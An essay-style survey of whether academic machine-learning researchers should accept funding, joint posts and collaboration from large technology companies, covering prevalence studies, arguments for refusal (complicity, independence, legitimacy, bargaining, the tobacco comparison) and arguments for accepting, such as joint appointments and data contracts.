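# Whether academic machine-learning researchers should refuse money and collaboration from large technology companies

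## What academics take from technology companies, and how common it is

Technology companies pay for university machine-learning researchers' projects, support their doctoral students, lend them computing power, employ them part-time and write papers with them. These companies sell products that the research improves, and some of these academics publish criticism of those products. Researchers disagree about whether to keep taking the money.

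A large technology company is a firm, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds or deploys AI at scale and funds outside research. Some are also platform companies, which run services, such as search engines or social networks, through which other people communicate or trade. A company tie is any funding, employment, co-authorship, data access or computing credit that links an academic to a company.

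A tie to a company is a conflict of interest if it could bias the researcher's judgement, even if it doesn't. Such conflicts are a long-standing concern in medicine and public health. Young, Katell and Krafft note in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that the concern in those fields is about companies that fund evaluations of their own products. Dual use, the capacity of research to serve both beneficial and harmful ends, is a separate issue, because researchers with no company ties can also produce dual-use work. Some authors use the term only for deliberate harmful reuse.

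### The forms a tie takes

Terms differ from contract to contract, and universities seldom publish them. The usual pattern looks like this:

| Tie | Who chooses the topic | Who can delay publication | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The researcher, often within an area the donor names | Nobody at the company | The university or the researcher |
| Sponsored research agreement | Both sides, in a written project plan | The company, for a fixed review period | Usually the university, with a licence option for the company; sometimes the company |
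| Doctoral fellowship | The student proposes, the company picks winners | Normally nobody at the company | The university or the student |
| Internship | The company | The company | The company |
| Computing credits | The researcher proposes, the company approves | Normally nobody at the company | The university or the researcher |
| Data or model access | The researcher, within what the company opens up | The company, if the agreement includes a review | The researcher owns the findings, the company keeps the data or model |
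| Joint post | Depends on which employer the work is for | The company, for work done on its time | Split by contract |
| Conference sponsorship | The conference's programme committee | Nobody at the company | The authors |

University administrators care most about the distinction between the first two rows. A gift is company money that comes without a contract over the topic, results or ownership of the research, though the company can still specify a research area. In November 2026, UC San Diego announced $500,000 from the chip designer Qualcomm for research combining AI and microelectronics. Under ordinary gift terms, researchers don't need Qualcomm's approval to publish. But the company has chosen the area, and professors who hope for another gift know that. Google and Amazon also set up many of their faculty awards as gifts.

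A sponsored research agreement is a contract under which a company pays for a stated project. The company typically reviews drafts before publication, often for 30 to 90 days, so that it can remove confidential information and file patents. This review lets the company delay publication but not block it, and many universities will not sign a contract that lets a company block publication. The extent of the company's rights depends on what the university's lawyers negotiated.

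Large deals can mix several of these forms. UCLA's engineering school launched a $125 million semiconductor hub in 2026 with Broadcom, Applied Materials, GlobalFoundries, Meta and Synopsys. Its stated mission is sustained collaboration between faculty and those companies, according to Evertiq's *UCLA Samueli launches $125 million semiconductor hub* (2026). Only Meta is a large technology company in the sense above; the other four make chips, chip-making equipment or design software. Readers can't answer the table's questions from the total alone, because a hub can include gifts, contracts and donated equipment, each on its own terms. Labs in UCLA's computer science department also have smaller arrangements with Amazon and Coco Robotics, according to a column in the student newspaper Daily Bruin, *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026).

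Internships and joint posts differ from the rest because the academic becomes the company's employee, if only for a summer or two days a week, and is then subject to its internal review. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares technology companies' research funding with the tobacco industry's, cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics. An academic who writes a paper with a Google researcher may have to wait for the same clearance. Joint posts can also give companies a part in running an institute. The Vector Institute in Toronto got about a third of its money from industry, and *The Grey Hoodie Project* lists a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia among its past or present faculty.

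When a company provides computing credits or data access, its influence comes mostly from deciding whether to renew them. It doesn't need to forbid a paper if the researchers depend on it for their next experiment. Company money can also pass through a public body. For example, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

Sponsorship is the loosest tie, because the money goes to an event and not to a researcher, and it is close to universal. Abdalla and Abdalla count at least two large technology companies in the top sponsorship tier of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, every year from 2015, and later more than five. Google sponsored FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in machine learning, in each of the first three years they checked. Sponsors do not select the papers, but company employees hold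 many of the organising positions. In *Irresponsible AI*, Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) count seven company employees among the twelve members of the NeurIPS 2025 board, plus its treasurer and secretary.

### How many academics have a tie

The best-known count is also Abdalla and Abdalla's. They searched the published CVs and web pages of tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They looked for grants or awards, at any point in a career, from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Nvidia. Of the 267 professors, 77 had received such money, 72 had not, and 118 had published too little information to tell.

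The figure that people quote from this is 52%, which is 77 out of the 149 professors with known funding. It assumes that the missing 118 resemble the rest, and they may not. A professor with a Google award has some reason to keep a detailed CV online, which would make 52% too high. A professor who would rather not advertise the money has a reason to keep a thin one, which would make it too low. If one assumes nothing about the 118, the true share lies somewhere between

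- 77 / 267 = 29%, if none of them had company money, and
- (77 + 118) / 267 = 195 / 267 = 73%, if all of them did.

Even 73% could be too low, because Abdalla and Abdalla assumed that published CVs were complete and counted a professor who left off an award as a "no".

The share was much higher when Abdalla and Abdalla also counted company support during graduate study and any past employment, including internships and consulting. Of the 148 professors with enough information, 125 (84%) had a financial association by this definition. The share would be 47% if none of the professors with missing information had one, and 91% if all of them did. The definition is broad enough to include someone whose only tie is a student internship twenty years ago. Abdalla and Abdalla say they do not think an old fellowship consciously biases anyone, but they worry about repeated exposure to a company's way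 of seeing things.

They also looked separately at faculty who had published on the ethics of AI. Of those with known funding, 19 of 33 (58%) had direct company money, the same share as among all AI faculty (48 of 83). On the wider measure, the figures were 32 of 33 for the ethics group and 75 of 85 for all AI faculty, a difference of about three people in a group of 33. The survey suggests that ethicists take company money about as often as the colleagues whose work they assess, and it gives little reason to think that companies single them out for funding.

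Google alone had funded 44 of the 77. Among professors whose funding was known, the share who had taken money from large technology companies ranged from 40% at Berkeley to 61% at MIT. All four departments are rich and famous, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against extending the result to academics in general. The data are also more than five years old.

### How many papers acknowledge company money

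A count of papers gives a much smaller number. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covered 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, using Scopus, a publication database that extracts funders' names from papers' acknowledgements. About 10% acknowledged company funding, 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funders, and the rest named no funder. Over a longer period, the company share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

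The true share is probably higher than 10%, because authors sometimes forget or omit acknowledgements. But Gnewuch and Ruas use "Big Tech" loosely in their title. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, which gave 216 company names after they merged the variants. The share from large technology companies alone must be lower than the share from all 216. The data also excludes NeurIPS, because their version of the database did not cover it.

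They found that the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. These figures don't show what caused the difference. Companies may back researchers who were already well known, and papers that introduce widely used software get many citations.

The finding that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other two groups, is more quotable than the medians but weaker evidence. The percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded group's h5-index of 570 means that 570 of its papers from the five years had at least 570 citations each, and 570 is 12% of the group's 4,801 papers. A paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact if it was company-funded, 893 if it had public and non-profit funding, and only 380 if it was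 unfunded. The h5-index also grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing one by the other gives small groups higher percentages, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest. Funding type does not explain much of the variation either. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and read it as 13.3% of the variance, but the variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is just under 2%.

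Insularity is the tendency of company-funded papers to cite one another. Gnewuch and Ruas took the share of company-funded papers' citations that went to other company-funded papers and subtracted the average of that share across all three funding groups. The difference was small, at 2 percentage points, or 3 when company-funded papers are compared with the other two groups alone. On the same measure, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers both cited their own group more disproportionately, so the "greater insularity" in the paper's full title is hard to reconcile with its results. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with an average reference age of 4.8 years against about 5 for unfunded papers, a difference of three or four months.

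Half of the surveyed professors have had company money but only a tenth of papers acknowledge it, mostly because the two studies count different things. The survey counts any professor who has received a company award at least once in their career, while the other study counts a paper only if company money supported it and its authors said so. If half of all professors have had company money and acknowledge it on one paper in five, and everyone publishes at the same rate, 10% of papers will carry an acknowledgement. The samples also differ, since the survey covers four elite North American departments and the study of papers covers authors from everywhere. Gifts that pay for a student's conference travel or a lab's general costs may never appear in an acknowledgement. Authors also had weak habits of disclosure for most of the period. NeurIPS began to require a funding statement only in 2020,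 according to *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

### How many papers have company authors

A third way to measure the tie is by authorship. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied the 100 most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, the other long-running machine-learning conference, in 2008/09 and 2018/19. It focused on influential papers because they shape what the field values. In that sample, the share of papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% to 47% between the two periods, and the share with an author from any company, large or small, rose from 24% to 55%. The most widely circulated version of the large-company figure, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also give, wrongly applies it to all papers at the two conferences.

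Over half of the most cited papers had a company author, but the share among all papers was lower. Birhane and colleagues cite a count by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, in which the share rose from about 10% at both ICML and NeurIPS in 2005 to 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS in 2019. Google alone had a researcher on 167 of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS in 2019, or 12%.

Newer counts suggest this was near the peak. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. The share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that universities and companies jointly wrote 1,919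 of 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences from 2010 to 2023, about 9%. The share of these joint papers also rose until 2020 or 2021 and then fell. In machine learning specifically, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a company collaboration rate of 11.4% for 2020 to 2024, well below the rate for the previous period.

The fall in the share of company authors doesn't show that companies are withdrawing from universities. Gnewuch and Ruas think that companies are moving their own research from conferences to reports on their websites, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that firms now hold back the work closest to their products. Either change would lower that share without reducing company funding for academics. The UCLA hub also dates from well after the share peaked.

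The share of papers with company collaborators also varies widely. In research on web search, it was 40% to 60% throughout the period that *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* covers. In research on language processing from 2000 to 2024, it was 28%, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), and about nine in ten of that 28% also had a university author. At the Brazilian conference that *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) examines, it was 7%. The practice extends beyond the United States. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, the two companies with the most joint papers were Microsoft's research lab in Asia and Alibaba, and eight of the ten most active academic institutions were Chinese.

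*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that joint papers among AI preprints were rarer in every month from 2021 to 2025 than they would have been if authors had teamed up at random. This does not show that company ties are rare. People mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, so joint papers would fall short of that baseline even in a field with a great many company ties.

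### Whose decision it is

The decision to refuse can be made at several levels. A single researcher decides whether to apply for an award or put their name on a joint paper. The head of a lab decides for a group, including students whose stipends depend on the decision and who may have had no say in it. A department, university or conference can bind everybody, for instance by turning away certain sponsors or refusing to sign certain contracts. An argument that holds at one level may fail at another. One professor who turns down an award changes very little in the field as a whole, while a university that bans such awards changes more but also decides for staff who see nothing wrong with them.

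People give three main answers. The first is to refuse, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues include "strategic refusal" of company funding and collaboration among the steps they recommend to AI researchers. The second is to accept, and to trust researchers and peer review to keep the work honest. The third is to accept only under rules that institutions set, from compulsory disclosure to a ban on particular kinds of ties. Abdalla and Abdalla lean towards the third because they regard the conflict of interest as systemic and think effective solutions have to come from governments or institutions, not individual professors.

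## The case for refusing

Researchers who want their colleagues to refuse company money make four main arguments. The complicity argument is that someone who helps a harmful company shares responsibility for the harm. The independence argument is that nobody can rely on academics to judge a company that pays them. The legitimacy argument is that academic names make a company look more responsible than it is. The bargaining argument is that companies need academics, who can therefore win changes by withholding their help.

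People often make several of these arguments at once, but each argument rules out different things. Someone who wants to bargain with Google has reason to object when a colleague in computer graphics takes a Google award, while someone who cares only about independence has no reason to object.

### Complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Applied to technology companies, the argument runs:

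1. The company does serious harm, or equips others to do it.
2. Researchers who help the company contribute to that harm.
3. It is wrong to contribute to serious harm without a very good reason, and a grant isn't one.
4. So researchers should not help the company.

Staff at the University of Edinburgh gave specific grounds for the first premise in March 2026, when more than 350 people signed an open letter against renewing the university's contract with OpenAI. *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that they cited court cases over harm and deaths, low pay for content moderators, energy use, and a partnership that puts OpenAI's tools into the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI called the letter misleading, and the university said it would discuss the concerns with the letter's writers. Edinburgh pays OpenAI as a customer, whereas a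 researcher with a grant receives money and supplies know-how. In both cases, the complicity argument depends on what the company gains.

This argument therefore counts much more against technical help than against a gift for unrelated work. A professor who makes face recognition more accurate under contract to a company that sells it to the police has contributed something the police will use. If the same company gives another professor $80,000 to study bird migration, the company has less money and its face recognition does not improve. The gift may earn the company some goodwill, but that is a separate concern about legitimacy.

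The argument also applies to work that no company paid for. The mathematician Nestor Guillen notes in *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) that PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, came partly out of a US National Science Foundation grant that supported Larry Page and Sergey Brin as graduate students. A researcher who refuses all company grants but publishes a better face-recognition method has helped the company more than the colleague who works on birds. Anyone who takes complicity seriously therefore has to choose topics carefully, even after refusing company money.

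Tasmin Chu, a graduate student in mathematics at Caltech, wants a much broader refusal. In August 2026 Chu wrote that mathematicians have "moral obligations to resist AI companies" and should refuse all gifts from them and partnerships with them, according to *News, rumors, gossip* in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner. The complicity argument alone doesn't justify refusing all gifts. That requires one of the other arguments, or the further premise that these companies are so bad that nobody should deal with them.

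The first objection is that the companies are often intermediaries. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that a firm which sells face recognition to the police is not doing the policing, and the researcher is even further removed. The reply is that distance matters less when the researcher knows what the product is for. Young and colleagues recount that in 2018 the surveillance firm Palantir had a $39 million contract with US immigration enforcement to maintain a database of immigrants and their relationships. Anyone who worked on that database knew its purpose. But someone who improves a general-purpose language model can't foresee most of its uses, and philosophers disagree about how much responsibility that person bears for them. The complicity argument therefore supports refusing particular projects better than it supports refusing whole companies.

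### Independence

The independence argument doesn't need the company to be harmful. It needs only the possibility that it is, and a public that wants to know:

1. Governments and the public rely on academics to judge what technology companies' products do.
2. Company money gives academics a reason to go easy on the company and exposes them to its way of seeing things, whether or not they notice.
3. Outsiders can't tell which of the funded academics this has affected.
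4. So people who judge a company should not take its money.

In December 2020, a week after Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, Rediet Abebe said on a panel at NeurIPS that she would refuse funding from Google. Abebe was a co-founder of the group Black in AI and was about to become an assistant professor at Berkeley. She accepted that one person might keep their funding from influencing their work, but said that "in aggregate there's going to be an influence", as VentureBeat reported. She argued that if many people take money from the same source, the community shifts towards work that serves that source.

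This shift doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose 100 researchers study social media, and 30 of them prefer to treat its problems as engineering faults. If a company funds 20 of those 30 and nobody else, no one changes their mind, but the 20 can hire more students and run larger studies. Good character doesn't prevent this, and one professor's refusal does little to stop it. Abebe also called on more senior academics to speak up.

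Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google has used the same reasoning as theirs against its critics. When the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, published work critical of the company, Google questioned that work on the grounds that Oracle, which stood to gain from harming Google, funded the group.

In June 2025, Dutch academics asked their university boards to reconsider "any direct financial relationships" with AI companies and to keep scholarly discussion free from the conflicts of interest that industry funding causes (Guest, van Rooij and colleagues, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, 2025). Most of their letter is about chatbots in teaching, which they want universities to ban from student assignments because they think students lose skills by using them. That is a reason not to buy the products, but it has little bearing on whether a professor should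 accept a grant. On research money, the letter relies on the independence argument and a comparison with tobacco and petroleum companies.

The argument that researchers should refuse company money to stay independent is strongest for those who study a company's harms. It hardly applies to a professor who proves theorems about optimisation, because a reader can check a proof without trusting its author. Abdalla and Abdalla similarly regard company money as "likely more acceptable" for technical problems, but say that anyone who claims to study the technology's effect on society should be financially independent of the companies. Some of these studies may happen only at universities. Companies' own safety research concentrates on testing and alignment before release and pays less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority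 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Young and colleagues describe an audit of software that Pymetrics sells for scoring job applicants on game-like tests. Pymetrics paid a team at Northeastern University to do the audit and limited it to criteria the company supplied. The audit paper, published at FAccT in 2021, had eight authors, four of whom worked at Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

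The audit tested the software against a standard from US employment guidelines, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If white applicants have the highest pass rate, at 50%, at least 40% of Black applicants should pass. The software met the standard. Young and colleagues don't show that this finding was wrong, and they accept that a team with no tie to the company might have reached it. They object that the team adopted the company's definition of fairness and didn't address larger questions about hiring. They also doubt that the team would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, which is plausible but a guess.

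Many academics answer that peer review catches biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla heard this from colleagues while drafting their paper, and reply that medicine and public health also have peer review but did not regard it as a solution. Evidence from drug trials supports their reply. Young and colleagues cite reviews in which company sponsorship was associated with results that favoured the sponsor, even when the methods were rigorous, because of selective publication and slanted interpretation. Peer reviewers can't assess a study that nobody ran or a result that nobody submitted. The drug trials don't show how large the effect is in machine learning.

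Some of the critics have company ties themselves. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google and Meg Young at Microsoft Research, and both say so in their papers. Their work shows that ties don't stop everyone from criticising companies. But the independence argument is about whom outsiders can rely on, and criticism of a former employer is easier to trust than praise of one.

### Dependence without a grant

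Refusing grants may not be enough to make researchers independent. Meredith Whittaker argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Because a few companies hold that data and computing power, academics who want to work on modern AI depend on them even if they have never had a grant from one, and the companies can shape what the public does and does not learn about AI.

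Whittaker, who worked at Google and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, compares this with the US military's influence on science during the Cold War. The military shaped what academics studied and helped punish those who dissented. She sees technology companies similarly sidelining critics, which leaves critical researchers in "a treacherous position" when the public most needs their work. In *The steep cost of capture*, she urges academics and technology workers to name the bias openly and organise politically, according to a summary by Shah (2025).

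Shah agrees with much of this but raises two difficulties. One is that newer companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, have also assembled the computing power and talent they need, so the old giants don't control the field. Shah admits that this leaves researchers just as dependent on industry's goodwill. A researcher who falls out with one company can at most try another, and the companies share an interest in light regulation.

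The other, more serious difficulty is that academics may have moved to large models because large models work, and not because companies paid for the move. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that, over the history of AI, methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. If he is right, the case that money distorted the field's choice of methods is weaker, but academics' dependence on companies is worse, because they can't afford to run the best methods alone.

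### Borrowed legitimacy

The legitimacy argument is about what a company gains from being seen with academics:

1. The public and lawmakers trust academics more than they trust companies.
2. When academics associate with a company in public, some of that trust passes to the company, whether or not it behaves any better.
3. The company can use the trust to head off criticism and regulation.
4. So academics should not lend their names to a company that hasn't earned them.

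The Pymetrics audit is another example. Young and colleagues report that the company went on to market its software as "independently audited", although it had paid for the audit and its staff had co-written the paper. They say the company was taking advantage of the paper's acceptance at FAccT. But the company post they cite is dated May 2020, before the 2021 conference, so it is better evidence that Pymetrics used the academics' involvement than that it used the conference's approval. They also report that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited research from an MIT lab and the organisation Cortico as independent evidence to the US House of Representatives, although Twitter had been working closely with both.

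Young and colleagues make the same charge against FAccT as a whole. They argue that technology companies sponsor the conference to certify their commitment to ethics. Because it publishes company-funded studies alongside critical ones, the critics who write and review for it end up endorsing work they would otherwise reject. A critic's presence may even help a sponsor more than a supporter's. At the 2020 conference, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair of activist magazines. Young and colleagues admired the event but think it helped give Google a radical image among attendees.

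This argument is a reason to refuse publicised partnerships, sponsorships and advisory boards. It explains better than the complicity argument does why researchers from Cardiff and Amsterdam withdrew from a privacy conference in 2018 over Palantir's sponsorship. They weren't giving Palantir technical help, but they would have taken part in an event that carried its name.

An unpublicized gift doesn't help a company look responsible, so this argument is in tension with the previous one. Readers who care about independence want every payment disclosed, but disclosure can help the company's image. A researcher who takes the money could address both concerns by declaring it in papers and forbidding the company to advertise it.

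People who join company initiatives say they can do more good inside than outside. The usual test case is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon set up in 2016 to work out good practice. It grew to more than 100 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International. The human rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. Terah Lyons, then the partnership's director, told VentureBeat that changing the behaviour of large technology companies takes time.

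A company benefits from its partners' names on the first day, but they gain influence over it only later, if at all. Academics who want to work from inside can protect themselves by saying in advance what they expect to change and when they will leave if it doesn't. The Partnership on AI's record doesn't show that every such effort fails, since Access Now speaks for only one member.

Young and colleagues ask the FAccT conference for fuller disclosure, a public registry of research funding, many more activists among its participants, and open debate in place of apparent consensus. They do not conclude that academics should refuse all company money.

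### Bargaining power

The last argument treats refusal as a strike:

1. Companies need things that academics supply, such as research, expertise and credibility.
2. If enough academics withheld these together, companies would find it cheaper to change than to go without.
3. The changes would be worth more than what academics lose in the meantime.
4. So academics should withhold their help until companies change.

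Guillen supplies the first premise for mathematicians, arguing that they "hold the power" to defeat the AI companies' plans because the technology runs on their theories and methods. But Guillen says they have been giving this expertise away or "selling it for nothing". In return, a chosen few get access to the companies' internal models, some after signing non-disclosure agreements, and everybody else gets an occasional free month of a chatbot. Guillen calls this a patronage system. Instead of a strike, the essay proposes measures including a special tax on large technology companies, a licence fee, and part public ownership of any company that relies on federally funded research. Only governments could grant these demands, however badly a company needed mathematicians.

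This argument rules out the most of the four, because it applies to anything the company values, including harmless and useful work. A researcher who finds security flaws in a company's products would have to stop, or at least stop telling the company. The refusal would end when the company gives way. But the argument gives no reason to cut a tie that the company wouldn't miss, and it can't easily cover published research, because academics can't publish a result and withhold it from Google.

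The obvious weakness in the case for refusing is that companies have most of the bargaining power. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) notes that academics who collaborate with industry "often face asymmetries in their bargaining positions", and recommends legal representation for them, codes of practice, and public laboratories that are financially independent of industry. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies also employ large research teams, with budgets far above those of the richest academic labs. Companies may also need mathematicians less each year. Guillen reports that OpenAI released nearly 400 mathematics papers at once in 2026, though some were wrong and others unreadable.

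A supporter can reply that the imbalance is between one academic and one company, and that a whole field acting together is harder to replace. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* reports that more than a thousand mathematicians have pledged not to work for AI companies. Companies also can't produce an outsider's judgement in-house, however good their models get.

The reply depends on researchers refusing together, even though each has a reason not to. A researcher who accepts a grant gets the money and still benefits from anything the others win. Doctoral students also can't hold out for years as tenured professors can. Guillen expects a growing public need for people who can understand and control language models. If Guillen is right, the customers for that skill will include governments and consumers as well as the companies, and academics may have more influence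 over AI by working with these customers than by striking.

### The comparison with tobacco

Critics of company funding often support the independence and legitimacy arguments by comparing large technology companies to the tobacco industry. The Dutch letter makes the comparison in a few lines, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* adds the asbestos and fossil fuel industries. Abdalla and Abdalla develop the tobacco comparison in the most detail.

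In 1954, after *Reader's Digest* had told millions of Americans about the link between smoking and lung cancer, tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate closely with those who safeguard public health. They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which in 1986 boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

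Abdalla and Abdalla find four goals behind such funding and look for a parallel to each among technology companies. These are some of their examples:

| Goal | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Lawyers in a 1990 trial showed jurors a list of the universities that the Council funded | Google publicises how many papers on responsible AI it releases each year |
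| Influence universities' events and decisions | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a Toronto law conference after law students there helped to get a shop charged with selling tobacco to a minor | Google planned and sponsored a conference on antitrust, with a token critic among the guests |
| Influence scientists' questions | The Council rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, and the industry funded work on other causes of lung cancer, such as pet birds | Companies choose which academics' proposals on AI ethics to fund |
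| Find friendly academics | Philip Morris sought European scientists with no previous tobacco ties to testify against rules on second-hand smoke | Google's Eric Schmidt cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it |

The evidence in the tobacco column is much stronger than the evidence in the technology column. Court cases forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, so historians know why lawyers turned down certain grants. When Abdalla and Abdalla wrote in 2021, no litigation had produced similar evidence about technology companies' academic funding, and they say they can't prove that the companies intended to influence academia. The third row is the weakest because every funder chooses among proposals, and Google's leaked instructions about tone went to its own scientists, not to professors with grants.

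Abdalla and Abdalla concede two more differences between tobacco and technology companies. It is far easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. And most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarette makers. They also acknowledge that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research, but that reaction is not evidence about Google.

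In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, Mohamed Abdalla said that anyone who thinks technology companies should be allowed influence that tobacco companies are denied ought to justify the difference. He cited Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's interests. But that article is about who shapes policy. Its closest equivalent in AI would be a rule about who advises governments on regulation, and the article gives no reason to stop a company from paying for work on faster training methods.

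The argument about how funding works still holds after these concessions. The Council's grantees could do honest and even excellent cancer research, and the companies still gained, because they had a list to show jurors and had drawn scientists away from studying smoking. The same thing can happen wherever a company picks the projects, whatever its motives and however good its products are.

It does not show that technology companies have a secret plan like the tobacco companies', or that researchers should never accept their money. Because harm is hard to prove, a researcher can't be sure of contributing to a wrong, which weakens the complicity argument. But the same difficulty strengthens the case for independence. The effects of recommendation algorithms are in dispute, unlike the fact that cigarettes kill, so the public needs neutral experts it can trust to study them.

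Abdalla and Abdalla suggest moving research on AI ethics out of computer science departments, so that technical researchers could keep their company ties and ethicists would have none. But the two jobs can overlap. Someone who designs a statistical test for bias is doing technical work, and a company may then use that test to show that its hiring software is fair.

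## The case for accepting

Academics who work with technology companies usually defend a particular arrangement by pointing to the work it lets them do. Some of them do the kind of ethics research that Abdalla and Abdalla want to keep free of company money. They mainly argue that a good study helps people no matter who paid for it. They add that working with a company lets them improve a product that billions of people use, while outside critics can only hope that someone there reads their papers.

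*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (2025) argues that working with companies shows academics which problems matter in practice and gives them more influence over how engineers build AI. It recommends joint grants, and "reverse sabbaticals" that bring company researchers into universities. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) recommends academic labs inside companies, because people who design AI tools for workers need to see how the work gets done.

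Such collaboration is still rare in some fields. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that only 13 of 95 studies had both academic and company authors, and that academics alone wrote the other 82. The review treats this as a gap to close, but people who want independent research on fairness could welcome it.

### Joint posts

The best-known defender of joint appointments is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and led Facebook's AI research while he was a professor at New York University. In a post for Facebook (2018), LeCun named eight researchers, including himself, who split their time between the company and six universities. They continued to teach, supervise students and publish. Facebook also gave millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money. In France, it increased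 the number of doctoral students it supported from 15 to 40.

According to Digital Trends, LeCun argued that professors bring back experience from industry that helps their students, and that contact with industry turns research into working technology sooner. He also told Fortune (2018) that joint posts were normal in law and medicine and looked strange in computer science only because they were new there.

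Critics called companies' hiring of professors a brain drain. Oren Etzioni, then head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire he believed that Facebook had first offered University of Washington professors posts that took 80% of their time, leaving one day a week for the university. Dan Weld, a professor there, said that companies were "eating the seed corn". LeCun replied that Facebook opened labs near universities so that professors could keep large research groups. Etzioni was competing with Facebook for the same people. His institute also let staff keep university posts, so he was objecting to the terms more than to the practice. More recently, Frazier (2026) warned in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as companies draw professors and students away.

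The comparison with medicine helps LeCun less than it seems to, because medicine is a precedent for outside work under supervision. The philosopher Craig Callender recounts in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?* that the US government made universities set up conflict-of-interest offices partly because drug companies were paying academics.

LeCun has since left Meta, Facebook's parent company, but he still holds posts in both industry and academia. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of the AI company AMI Labs and a professor at New York University.

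Defenders can also cite Yamauchi and Katsurai, who found that academics led most papers written jointly with companies, judging by the first author, and that the content of these papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers. Yamauchi and Katsurai also cite an earlier study in which joint papers were more likely to produce new and important knowledge. But the first author may be a student on an internship whose topic the company chose, and two papers on the same subject can reach opposite conclusions. Companies may also pick partners who were already doing original work.

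### A contract for a company's data

In *Position*, Bergemann and Ghili of Yale and Mekel-Bobrov of eBay (2026) describe a collaboration in unusual detail. In spring 2024, a university team set out to build an AI system that could haggle on a large online marketplace that the paper does not name. The company had millions of transcripts of real negotiations, which no university could have collected.

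The first draft of the contract gave the company everything the project produced, including software and methods. Lawyers exchanged dozens of versions over several months. The researchers then joined the negotiation and proposed a different dividing line, based on whether a model had learned from the company's data:

- The academics own the equations, model designs and training code, as well as any model that is untrained or has learned only from public or simulated data. They commit to publishing this work.
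- The company owns any model trained on its data, whoever designed it. The academics can run experiments on that model and publish the findings, but they can't distribute or sell it.
- The company gets 30 days to check a paper for confidential information and can ask for a delay of up to 90 days to file patents. It can't block publication by calling the methods confidential.

The project produced a contract template that other universities can use. Bergemann and colleagues report no results for the negotiating system, so their case is evidence of what academics can get from a company, but not of what the public gained.

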